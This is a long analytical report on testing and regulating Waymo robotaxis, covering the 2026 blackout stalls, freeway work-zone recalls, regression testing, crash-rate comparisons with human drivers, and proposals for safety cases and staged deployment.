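But an out-of-date notice could be dangerous. During the blackout, the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and power may come back street by street. Suppose a camera misses one working light in 1,000, as in the earlier example. In 7,000 crossings made after the power had returned but before Waymo withdrew the notice, cars would treat about seven working signals as dead. They would stop before crossing, but some of those signals would be red. A test of the notice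 should therefore include working signals inside the marked region and dead ones just outside it. It should also include cars that never receive the notice because the network is down.

Waymo also told the supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by urgency. The fire and emergency departments had both recommended feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to doing so. It gave no results from a load test or a later outage, so it is hard to say how well these changes work.

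The Fourth of July fireworks in 2026 provided some evidence, mostly unfavourable. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). After the show, robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Several ran out of charge in the gridlock and had to be towed. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some people were stuck behind Waymo cars for more than three hours.

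The problem this time was a crowd of more than 100,000 people rather than a power cut, so the event didn't test the outage notice. Critics also faulted the city's planning, and human drivers were stuck in the same gridlock. Waymo replied that it had served other big events successfully, including World Cup matches. Still, an event with a published date and place should be much easier to plan for than a substation fire, and Waymo could have kept its cars away or sent them in fully charged. The changes after the blackout seem to have dealt with one cause of mass stoppages, but the company still had trouble clearing the streets after a stoppage with a different cause.

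On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo paused its service at around 11 a.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, but at least two of its cars blocked flooded streets. Pausing is the right response to a flood. The time from the first blocked street to the pause would be a useful measure of any improvement, but Waymo has not published it.

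### Koopman's full rehearsal

Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He told Yoshida that San Francisco should hold a "full-dress rehearsal" before the next major earthquake, modelled on the full-scale emergency exercise that the Federal Aviation Administration requires airports to stage every three years. Such drills can reveal a wrong phone number, a hospital missing from a list or an emergency room that can't take 20 patients at once.

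For robotaxis, the city could close a few blocks on a Sunday morning, switch off the signals and have Waymo send in 50 cars. A fire engine would try to get through while dispatchers phoned the hotline and an officer directed traffic by hand. Observers would time how long the engine waited and how long it took to clear the blocks. If the company knew the date, it could bring in extra assistants, so the drill should use only the staff who would normally be on duty. Even then, 50 cars would place a much lighter load on the assistants than 829, so the city would have to combine the drill with a load test.

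Rehearsals also cost money and require street closures. A tabletop exercise, in which officials and company staff talk through an emergency, is cheaper and can expose gaps in a plan. But participants may assume, without checking, that somebody will answer the hotline.

Before the blackout, Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. In February 2026, SFMTA asked the Public Utilities Commission to work with the DMV to require emergency plans scaled to the size of a company's fleet. Companies would have to test the plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed addressing in the same proceeding.

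While reviewing Waymo's request to expand its service area, the commission's staff asked the company on 1 May how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, its measures to limit disruption and its messages to riders. Staff found the answer responsive and approved the expansion on 14 August, six weeks after the fireworks, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records. Staff relied on written descriptions and did not ask for a drill or a load test.

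San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the blackout and the risk that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff ruled the objection out of scope, saying they could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They referred questions about safe driving to the DMV and questions about broader policy to the commission's rulemaking. Staff may have read their powers correctly, but their decision allowed Waymo to expand without first showing that it could keep a larger fleet from blocking the streets in an emergency.

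## Repairing a failure and testing the repair: freeway work zones in 2026

When Waymo's cars began driving into closed freeway lanes in 2026, the company had to give federal regulators a dated account of what had gone wrong and how it planned to fix it. Such an account is part of a recall, the US legal procedure for correcting a safety defect, which for these cars usually means a software update. The law requires a recall even if the manufacturer has already fixed the fault. Waymo once recalled 1,212 cars because they sometimes failed to detect chains and gates, though it had updated them all months earlier, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. A recall's date is therefore a poor guide to when the cars improved, but the filing usually gives the dates of the failures, decisions and updates.

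Waymo had expected work zones to be different on freeways, even if it did not know the layouts that its cars would later fail to handle. When the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and police activity can differ on freeways, Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo had also generated synthetic scenarios and worked with the California Highway Patrol on procedures for freeway driving, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

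### Thirteen cars on three dates

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had not recognised the signs. An internal safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational measures to improve its awareness of closures.

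On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It gave two causes, which could act together: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard. The filing does not name the other hazard or give the number of cars affected by each cause. It also mentions "other events" without describing them, so the count of 13 is a minimum.

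A better list of planned closures could prevent failures like those in Phoenix, because a car with a ramp closure on its list doesn't need to read the sign. It would help less if a car on the freeway moves into a coned-off lane to get away from a truck. The April measures did not prevent the May failures, though Waymo may not have designed them for that situation.

Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo car in May, said it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It isn't clear whether his car was one of the seven, but his account fits Waymo's description of the defect, which is that a car may enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed.

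### What Waymo changed in June

Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and the company began updating its 3,871 freeway-capable cars on 16 June. In its first filing to NHTSA, on 17 June, Waymo only promised improvements. The amended version of 2 July describes them. Each change could introduce a new fault, and the last column of the table gives plausible examples, none of which Waymo has reported.

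| Change | Failure it addresses | New fault to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | The car misses or misreads a closure | It treats cones stored on the shoulder as a closure |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | It enters a closed lane to avoid something else | It hits a stopped lorry when the closed lane was empty |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a construction zone | It drives fast near workers | It slows sharply on an open freeway and the driver behind hits it |
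| Better response to emergency vehicles in construction zones | It drives on when police want it to stop | It stops in traffic for a patrol car parked behind a barrier |
| Better identification of planned closures | It takes a closed ramp | It relies on a list that omits a closure |
| More remote assistance after a car has entered | It cannot get out safely | It waits among the workers for an answer |

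Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating its driverless cars on 29 June. The filing doesn't specify that only updated cars used freeways during those four days, though sending out cars without the update would have been reckless. Public freeway rides returned more slowly, starting in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

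Neither version of the filing describes a test of the repair or gives a number of scenarios, a failure rate or a pass criterion. Waymo may have tested the new software thoroughly, but outsiders can't check this. The steps below are how engineers could test such a repair, not a record of what Waymo did.

### Making the old software fail again

Engineers should start with recordings from the 13 cars. Before trying the repair, they should run the old software on these recordings in simulation and confirm that it enters the closed lane again. If it doesn't, the simulation lacks whatever misled the car, such as glare on the cones or a truck drifting sideways, and success by the new software wouldn't show that the repair works.

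To check recognition, engineers can feed the recorded sensor data to the new software and note when it first detects the closure. The timing matters as much as the detection, because a car travelling at 65 miles an hour that detects the cones two seconds before reaching them has only 58 metres left, which is rarely enough to merge.

Testing how the software ranks hazards requires a simulation in which other traffic reacts. Engineers can start with a mild hazard, such as a truck slightly too close, and gradually make it more dangerous until the car chooses the closed lane. The old software presumably chose it when the danger was still too low. The repaired software should choose it only when staying out would probably mean a serious crash. If there are workers in the closed lane, the danger should have to be even greater, or the car should not enter at all.

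A developer could easily overcorrect. A very high weight on closed lanes in the cost formula from the start of the report would stop every incursion, but it would also keep the car from swerving into 200 metres of empty coned-off road when a lorry ahead stops suddenly. The test set therefore needs some scenarios in which the car should enter the closure.

Passing all 13 replays is weak evidence that the repair works, because the engineers used those drives to design it. They also need to test it on variants with different cone spacing, light, signs and traffic. A separate team should withhold some closures until the repair is finished, preferably whole sites rather than individual drives. If all seven Bay Area drives went past the same cones and the engineers can use six of them for tuning, testing on the seventh adds almost nothing.

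### Testing for new faults

A regression is a fault that a software change introduces into something that used to work. To find regressions, engineers run the old and new versions on a library of earlier scenarios and compare the results for each scenario.

Comparing only the totals can hide new failures that a repair introduces. Suppose the old version of the software fails 200 of 10,000 stored scenarios, and the new version passes 60 of those but fails 20 that the old one passed. The pass rate rises from 98 to 98.4 per cent. If the 20 new failures all involve children or ambulances, the developer still shouldn't release the new version.

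Chance also confuses the comparison, because simulated traffic and sensor errors vary from run to run. If each version fails each scenario by chance once in 1,000 runs, each pass through the library will produce about ten such failures, mostly in different scenarios. The comparison would then show about ten false repairs and ten false regressions. Engineers can tell real changes from chance ones by running every scenario whose result changed another hundred times on both versions.

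Waymo's school-bus recall is a clear example of a regression. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a conflict between this feature and the school-bus rule by changing how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, the software might treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

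Nobody had changed the rule about school buses, so a team that tested only the parts it had edited could have missed the problem. A test that ended once the car had stopped would also have missed it. Waymo's filing doesn't show whether the company ran a longer test before the release.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. It decided on a repair on 30 October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, after validation that it called successful. By then, police or local authorities had issued 12 citations related to the fault, but there had been no collisions.

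Austin school officials counted at least five violations after the repair, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of these could have involved cars that didn't have the update yet. But in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations under review came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, so missing updates can't explain them.

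The repair may still have removed the fault that Waymo found. The Austin violation of January 2026 looked the same but had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Engineers therefore need to test for the outcome, such as passing a stopped bus, as well as for the cause they repaired. The same applies to closed lanes, which a car can enter because it missed a sign, misread the cones or was avoiding a truck.

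### Releasing the repair in stages

After simulation and track tests, a developer can install new software on a few cars with backup drivers, then on a few driverless cars, and finally on the whole fleet. At each stage, the developer looks for failures and can go back to the old version. Waymo installed the school-bus repair over 12 days and the work-zone repair over about two weeks.

A small stage can reveal only fairly common faults. Suppose 50 cars each pass two freeway work zones a day, and the new software fails at one passage in 500. By the zero-failure bound, it would take about 1,500 passages, or 15 days, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If the software fails at one passage in 10,000, it would take 300 days. No company will wait that long before each release, so the later stages are in effect tests on the public, and the developer needs to keep watching for failures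 after the whole fleet has the update.

Testing in only one city also limits the evidence. A month of good results in Phoenix, where cars had missed ramp signs, would be useful for Phoenix, but those results might not apply to the Bay Area, where road crews may place their cones differently.

### When hundreds of clean passes mean little

Even these estimates are too optimistic, because they count every passage as a new test. The 13 spring events fell on three dates. If each date involved one closure, which the filing doesn't state, Waymo's software failed at only three layouts, and the 13 events weren't independent.

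Successes bunch together in the same way, because many cars pass the same cones. Statisticians estimate how much a clustered sample is worth with this formula:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of passages, m is the number at each closure, and ρ measures how similar the results at one closure are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 clean passages at three closures, m is 100. If ρ is 0.9, the effective sample size is 300 / 90.1, or about 3.3.

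Three hundred independent successes would support a failure rate below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but with an effective sample of 3.3, the failure rate at new closures could be almost 60 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is rough, since the formula wasn't designed for samples this small, but 300 clean passages at three sites are clearly much weaker evidence than one clean passage at each of 300 sites.

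Waymo's count of more than 10,000 construction-zone passages a day therefore can't show how well the repair worked. It would be more informative to publish the number of different closures and the number where any car entered a closed lane. A closure should count as new when the crew moves the cones, even on the same stretch of road.

Waymo could also publish how many cars safely handled each closure where others failed. If seven of eight cars that reached the cones on 18 May drove through them, the layout itself caused the failures. If it was seven of 700, something else must have contributed, such as a truck in the next lane, and engineers would need to look for it.

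The clusters also suggest a second fault, which is that Waymo responds too slowly once cars start failing. Suppose a Waymo car reaches a closure every five minutes and staff take half an hour to notice the first incursion and redirect the fleet. Six more cars will reach the cones before the fleet is redirected. Waymo hasn't given the times of the incursions on 19 April or 18 May, so the cars may have entered too close together for anyone to react. But a developer can easily test its response time by feeding a simulated incursion into its monitoring system during a normal shift and timing how long staff take to reroute the last car.

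### The November failures

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to recall documents summarised by Rivers. Some of the closed lanes were marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, and the cars could continue at high speed after entering, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

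The published count starts on 1 October, so it can't show that there were no incidents from July to September. Even if there were none, that would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because Waymo was bringing freeway rides back gradually and its cars may have encountered few new layouts.

In one incident, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November, but the recall documents report three cars in coned-off lanes on 9 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the Burlingame incident in the previous week. These could be one event that some reports misdate, or two events, each involving several cars.

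According to Potter, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding traffic back on 6 November. It briefly used the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down. The June repair had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway has no cones or work signs, so the improvement may not have applied. This is inferred from the filing's wording, and Waymo has not confirmed it.

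California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV's spokesman told KQED that the incidents had followed restrictions and corrective actions taken after 18 May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. Philip Koopman welcomed the order as firmer than regulators' earlier responses, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

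Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars, and announced them the next day. One concerned closed lanes and included Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, whereas the June recall had included only the fifth. By 30 November, the company still had no software remedy for closed lanes.

The other recall concerned intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. It followed the May crash, in which a car did not retain an officer's order to stop after losing sight of the officer. Waymo had linked no other collision to this fault, Tiền Phong reported. Waymo began installing the repair in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November. A regression test for this repair should include an officer who walks away after the signals come back on, because a car that now retains the order too long might stay stopped indefinitely.

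The November failures show that the June repair was incomplete, but it isn't clear from the public documents why Waymo's testing didn't prevent them. The tests may have lacked the layouts that the cars met in the autumn, or the simulated cones may have been too easy to detect. Waymo may also have found that the cars still failed at some rate and accepted it, or introduced a new fault in a later release. Each of these causes would need a different correction.

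Waymo says the 11 closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. The June filing mentions none for the spring events, though it doesn't explicitly rule them out. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a company statement describing the November recalls as "standard steps" in improving its technology. Waymo also claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers.

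That record matters when judging the service as a whole, but it provides little evidence about the risk to a road crew behind a row of cones. Eleven incursions without a collision are also too few to show that collisions are unlikely. Even if the incursions were independent, the chance of a collision per incursion could be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Keeping cars away from the problem

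Waymo's quickest repairs have restricted where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove into the water. That day the company imposed the weather and map limits described earlier, but it was still developing the final remedy when it reported the recall to NHTSA on 6 May. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions were too narrow.

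Something similar happened with closed lanes. Waymo adjusted its limits on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closures, but three cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. The company added further limits over the next two days. Restricting the cars was still right, since a company can do it within hours and a software repair takes weeks. But a restriction needs testing too, by checking what share of real closures it would have kept the cars away from.

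Restrictions also make it harder to measure whether the driving has improved. The expected number of incursions is:

incursions = N × (1 − c) × p

N is the number of closures the cars would meet without the restriction, c is the share the restriction lets them avoid, and p is the probability that a car enters a closure it meets. If N is 1,000 and p is 2 per cent, there would be 20 incursions without the restriction. Avoiding 90 per cent of the closures would reduce this to two, and so would a software repair that cut p to 0.2 per cent.

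The June remedy combined both kinds of change, so a fall in incursions over the summer could not have shown that the software had learned to handle closures. If the cars were avoiding closures mainly because they had a list of planned ones, they would still fail at an emergency closure that was not on it.

Waymo can measure p only by sending cars towards closures with the restriction switched off, first on a track and then with a backup driver. It has continued freeway tests with backup drivers, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that it may do so outside California. The California DMV wants evidence that driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reconsiders the ban. Results from several hundred different closures, with the number of backup-driver takeovers at each, would be much better evidence than a few more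 months without an incident.

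## Should these tests come before the backup driver is removed?

The California DMV demanded evidence about construction zones a year after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Some critics want regulators to require this kind of evidence before a company removes the backup driver. Others reply that Waymo's cars already crash much less than human drivers, so delay leads to more deaths.

### The case for testing first

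The critics' argument has three premises:

1. Road works and dead signals are foreseeable, because every city has them.
2. In driverless operation, nobody in the car can correct an error.
3. A staged test costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

If all three are true, regulators should make passing such tests a condition of driverless operation.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, comes closest to making this argument in full. After the Fourth of July gridlock, he wrote to the state's transportation secretary that companies should prove their cars are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them, KQED reported. He added that regulating for typical conditions is "no longer enough". He has little authority to set such a standard, even in San Francisco.

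Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, take narrower positions. After the blackout, Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't require some proof that companies could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal. Cummings wants federal rules on remote assistance, including backup arrangements for a catastrophic failure. Both would require extra permits once a fleet grows beyond a certain size. Those permits would address a failure like the blackout better than a single test before the first driverless trip, because a small fleet would not have overloaded the remote assistants.

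Koopman (2023) had made a broader complaint two years earlier, in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*. He told San Francisco's transport board that federal regulators had no safety tests for automated driving, and he compared state permits to a driver's licence issued without a test of proficiency.

Road works are foreseeable in general, but a particular arrangement of cones often isn't. A regulator could reasonably require a car to pass tests with an ordinary lane closure, a closed ramp and a dead signal, but not with every variation on them. Nobody in a driverless car can correct its errors, and remote assistants can help only if the car contacts them.

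The third premise is the most disputed. If driverless cars are much safer than the human drivers they replace, delaying them for testing also causes harm.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

The best independent evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

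Self-driving companies had to report even minor scrapes during those years, whereas people usually report only crashes that injure somebody or cause substantial damage. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies and kept the 22 per cent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies hadn't published their mileage.

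Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small.

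Chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference. With 64 crashes, the 95 per cent range for Waymo's rate is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, far below the human rate of 4.06. A few errors in reading the reports could not explain it either. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140. The comparison may favour human drivers, because people fail to report about half of all crashes.

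Waymo's own figures cover more driving. The company says that through June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

Waymo calculates these figures using police data from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32 per cent of such crashes that people don't report. In data to March 2026, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an adjusted human rate of 3.91, a reduction of 82 per cent. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 and the reduction would still be 73 per cent.

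Both comparisons have limits. The IIHS study includes no driverless freeway travel, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports another objection from Koopman, who thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update because the new version may be more dangerous.

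Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Zipper cites a calculation by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, based on Waymo's involvement in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. That is a higher rate than the average American driver's one death per 80 million miles. But Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash, and a fleet with exactly the average rate would have a 47 per cent chance of two or more fatal crashes in 127 million miles. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, accepts that the company hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

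Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, told Zipper in January that he hadn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of self-driving safety. The IIHS study partly addressed this objection in July, although it relied on the companies' own crash reports and Waymo's mileage figures. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets is now strong.

### What waiting would cost

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known estimate of how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars. It compared releasing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. It modelled hundreds of possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, sometimes hundreds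 of thousands more over several decades.

The study is a good argument against waiting for near-perfect cars, but a much weaker one against waiting a few weeks for tests. It also assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they are released. A company's safety on city streets doesn't establish that its cars will be safer than human drivers on freeways.

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate for a shorter delay. Waymo says that at four million miles a week, it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This matches its published rates. Human drivers have 0.23 such crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.01, so:

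(0.23 − 0.01) × 4 = 0.88 prevented per week

Stopping the whole fleet for three weeks would therefore lead to about 2.6 more serious-injury crashes. But a test before expansion would delay only the new service. If a new city would add 200,000 miles a week, a three-week delay would lead to about 0.13 more serious-injury crashes, or one for every seven or eight such delays.

Even this estimate may be too high, because it assumes that every mile Waymo drives replaces a mile driven by a person. Zipper reports that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. If the miles with passengers replaced miles in private cars and the rest replaced nothing, four million miles a week would prevent about 0.42 serious-injury crashes a week, or one every 17 days.

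Requiring a three-week track test before every software release would be a much greater burden, because developers release updates often and the tests would delay those that repair dangerous faults. A better rule would require developers to run the full set of scenarios in simulation before each release and repeat the track tests only when a change could affect the results. Regulators could also let developers release urgent safety repairs while the tests continue.

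Companies can keep a backup driver in the car until these tests are done, so passengers may not have to lose the service. Keeping the driver costs more in wages, and drivers can lose attention or be injured by hard braking, but the delay is less of a burden than grounding the cars.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

Crash comparisons leave out failures that don't cause a crash. The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the blackout did not affect Waymo's crash rate. The 24 known entries into closed freeway areas in 2026 didn't either, since Waymo's filings report no collisions from them.

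NHTSA has treated such failures as safety problems anyway. On 8 July 2026, it told developers in writing that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Its examples included cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

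Supporters could reply that these failures do little harm compared with the crashes the cars prevent. If each of the 24 freeway entries had a 5 per cent chance of seriously injuring a worker, the expected number of serious injuries would be 1.2. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars would have prevented about 26 serious-injury crashes between the first entry in April and the last in November.

This supports Waymo's service as a whole, but not its decision to drive on freeways before it could handle closures there. Waymo's estimate of prevented crashes comes from surface streets, and its cars could have kept preventing crashes there while carrying backup drivers on freeways. To justify removing those drivers, a company needs to compare the benefits and risks of driverless travel on freeways specifically.

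In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects more generally to relying on averages. He imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children hit on crosswalks by speeding cars that ran red lights. Few people would accept this, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

Koopman therefore proposes several minimum requirements, all of which a car must meet:

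r₁ ≤ t₁, r₂ ≤ t₂, …, rₙ ≤ tₙ

Each r is a measured risk or failure rate, and each t is the highest level that regulators and the people affected will accept. One requirement is an overall crash rate no worse than that of human drivers. Others include not shifting risk onto a vulnerable group, such as construction workers, and having no known defect that would justify a recall. A very low crash rate can't compensate for repeatedly driving into work zones. A car doesn't have to be perfect, and Koopman sees no reason to hold it back once it meets every requirement.

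Deciding who sets the limits is difficult. If the limits are too strict, people will keep dying in crashes that the cars would have prevented. But a limit on entering active work zones is easier to justify than most, because road workers depend on drivers staying out and have no say in whether a robotaxi comes past.

### What a fixed list of tests would miss

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, argues that regulators should judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. Like a video, a staged test shows only how a car behaves in one situation on one day. Nobody can test every road condition either, so a pass shouldn't be treated as proof of safety. But common conditions are still worth testing, because a car that fails at an ordinary lane closure isn't ready to meet one without a backup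 driver.

Tuning a car to a known test is a larger problem. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a car handles lane closures well. A good car passes the test 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent. If the car passes, the chance that it is good rises to about 93 per cent. If it fails, the chance falls from 80 to about 22 per cent.

If the developer has tuned a bad car to the published test so that it passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the regulator's confidence only from 80 to 81 per cent. Keeping the exact layouts secret, as Peng proposed, would prevent such tuning if testers also changed them regularly, because the developer sees another layout in each test.

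Keeping the tests secret makes it harder to give companies the certainty they want. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants objective standards that let manufacturers know whether their vehicles comply. A regulator could publish the permitted failure rate and the range of possible layouts, then draw the actual tests at random. Companies would then know what their cars must be able to do without knowing the exact layout of each test.

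Human driving tests seldom include road works, so opponents might also object to making cars pass a harder test. But it is reasonable to test driving software more thoroughly, because a fault in it can affect thousands of cars at once, as Waymo's did, whereas a new driver who misunderstands a closure is driving only one.

It is hard to know whether a test would have prevented Waymo's failures. A test with a closed ramp might well have revealed the fault in Phoenix, where six cars drove past closure signs. But a simple lane-closure test could have missed the problem in the Bay Area, where the failures may have depended on another hazard beside the cones.

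### A safety case with staged expansion

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can cover more than a fixed list of tests. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for developers to write one. Koopman led the original drafting of the standard.

UL 4600 lists many hazards and other topics, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that could show, once the cars are on the road, that part of the developer's safety argument was wrong. But it requires no particular road test and sets no numerical pass mark, so a developer could follow it without staging a test at a dead traffic signal.

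For driverless freeway travel, part of a safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car enters a closed lane at fewer than one closure in 1,000.
- **Argument:** it detects closures early enough to merge, and it doesn't use a closed lane to escape a minor hazard.
- **Evidence:** it has passed 3,000 different closures with a backup driver, and simulations of every takeover show that it would have stayed out of the closed lane.
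- **Monitoring:** the company counts entries and closures after launch, and withdraws the claim if the rate is too high.

The figure of 3,000 comes from the zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty test cars, spread across several cities and each finding five new closures a night, would need 30 nights to reach it. This is slow, but much faster than driving hundreds of millions of miles.

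Waymo says its system already goes through a formal safety review before deployment, and the company has published the acceptance criteria. Victor told Zipper that every major software update goes through a readiness review that includes road tests and simulation. The August 2025 release that caused the school-bus fault presumably passed such a review, which suggests that internal review alone isn't enough. An outside assessor needs access to the test results and the power to request more tests.

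A developer doesn't have to prove an ability that the car won't need. If the developer can't yet show that the car handles freeway closures, it can keep the car off freeways. Limiting the car's speed can also help, even when a closure is unexpected. A car that detects cones 100 metres ahead can stop comfortably from 35 miles an hour, but from 65 it would have to brake hard.

These limits work only for conditions the car can avoid, and it can't avoid power cuts or emergency lane closures on city streets. Tests of dead signals and ordinary lane closures should therefore come before any driverless service in a city, while freeway tests can wait until the company wants to use freeways.

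The following sequence is one way to put this into practice.

| Stage | Main limit | Evidence needed to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| City streets with a backup driver | No driverless trips | Simulation and basic track tests |
| Small driverless fleet | City streets only | Unseen variants of lane closures, dead signals and obstructions |
| Larger driverless fleet | City streets only | A load test of remote assistance at the new fleet size |
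| Driverless freeway trips | Freeways and weather named in the safety case | Several thousand different freeway closures with a backup driver |

A company should be able to reinstate backup drivers after removing them, and California's 2026 rules now allow this. The DMV can limit a fleet's size or the hours, roads or weather in which it operates, or require a test driver in certain conditions, according to the California State Assembly. Before, its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV could now require backup drivers on freeways again without stopping driverless service in the city.

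The federal government has tried something similar with Zoox. In July 2026, NHTSA exempted the company from parts of eight vehicle-safety standards so it could sell rides in its purpose-built cars. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the exemption lets NHTSA issue operating authorisations that can expand as the technology matures. NHTSA could use them to require work-zone tests before Zoox moves onto faster roads.

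### What the rules required in December 2026

In this comparison, a company demonstrates an ability if someone outside the company tests it or watches the car perform it. If the company only describes or certifies the ability, even with its own test results, we call that an assertion.

| Place | Main requirement | Road works and dead signals |
|---|---|---|
| California | Test miles, a safety case and DMV approval | Mostly asserted |
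| United Nations rules | Audited safety management, a safety case and three kinds of testing | Asserted with evidence, which authorities can examine |
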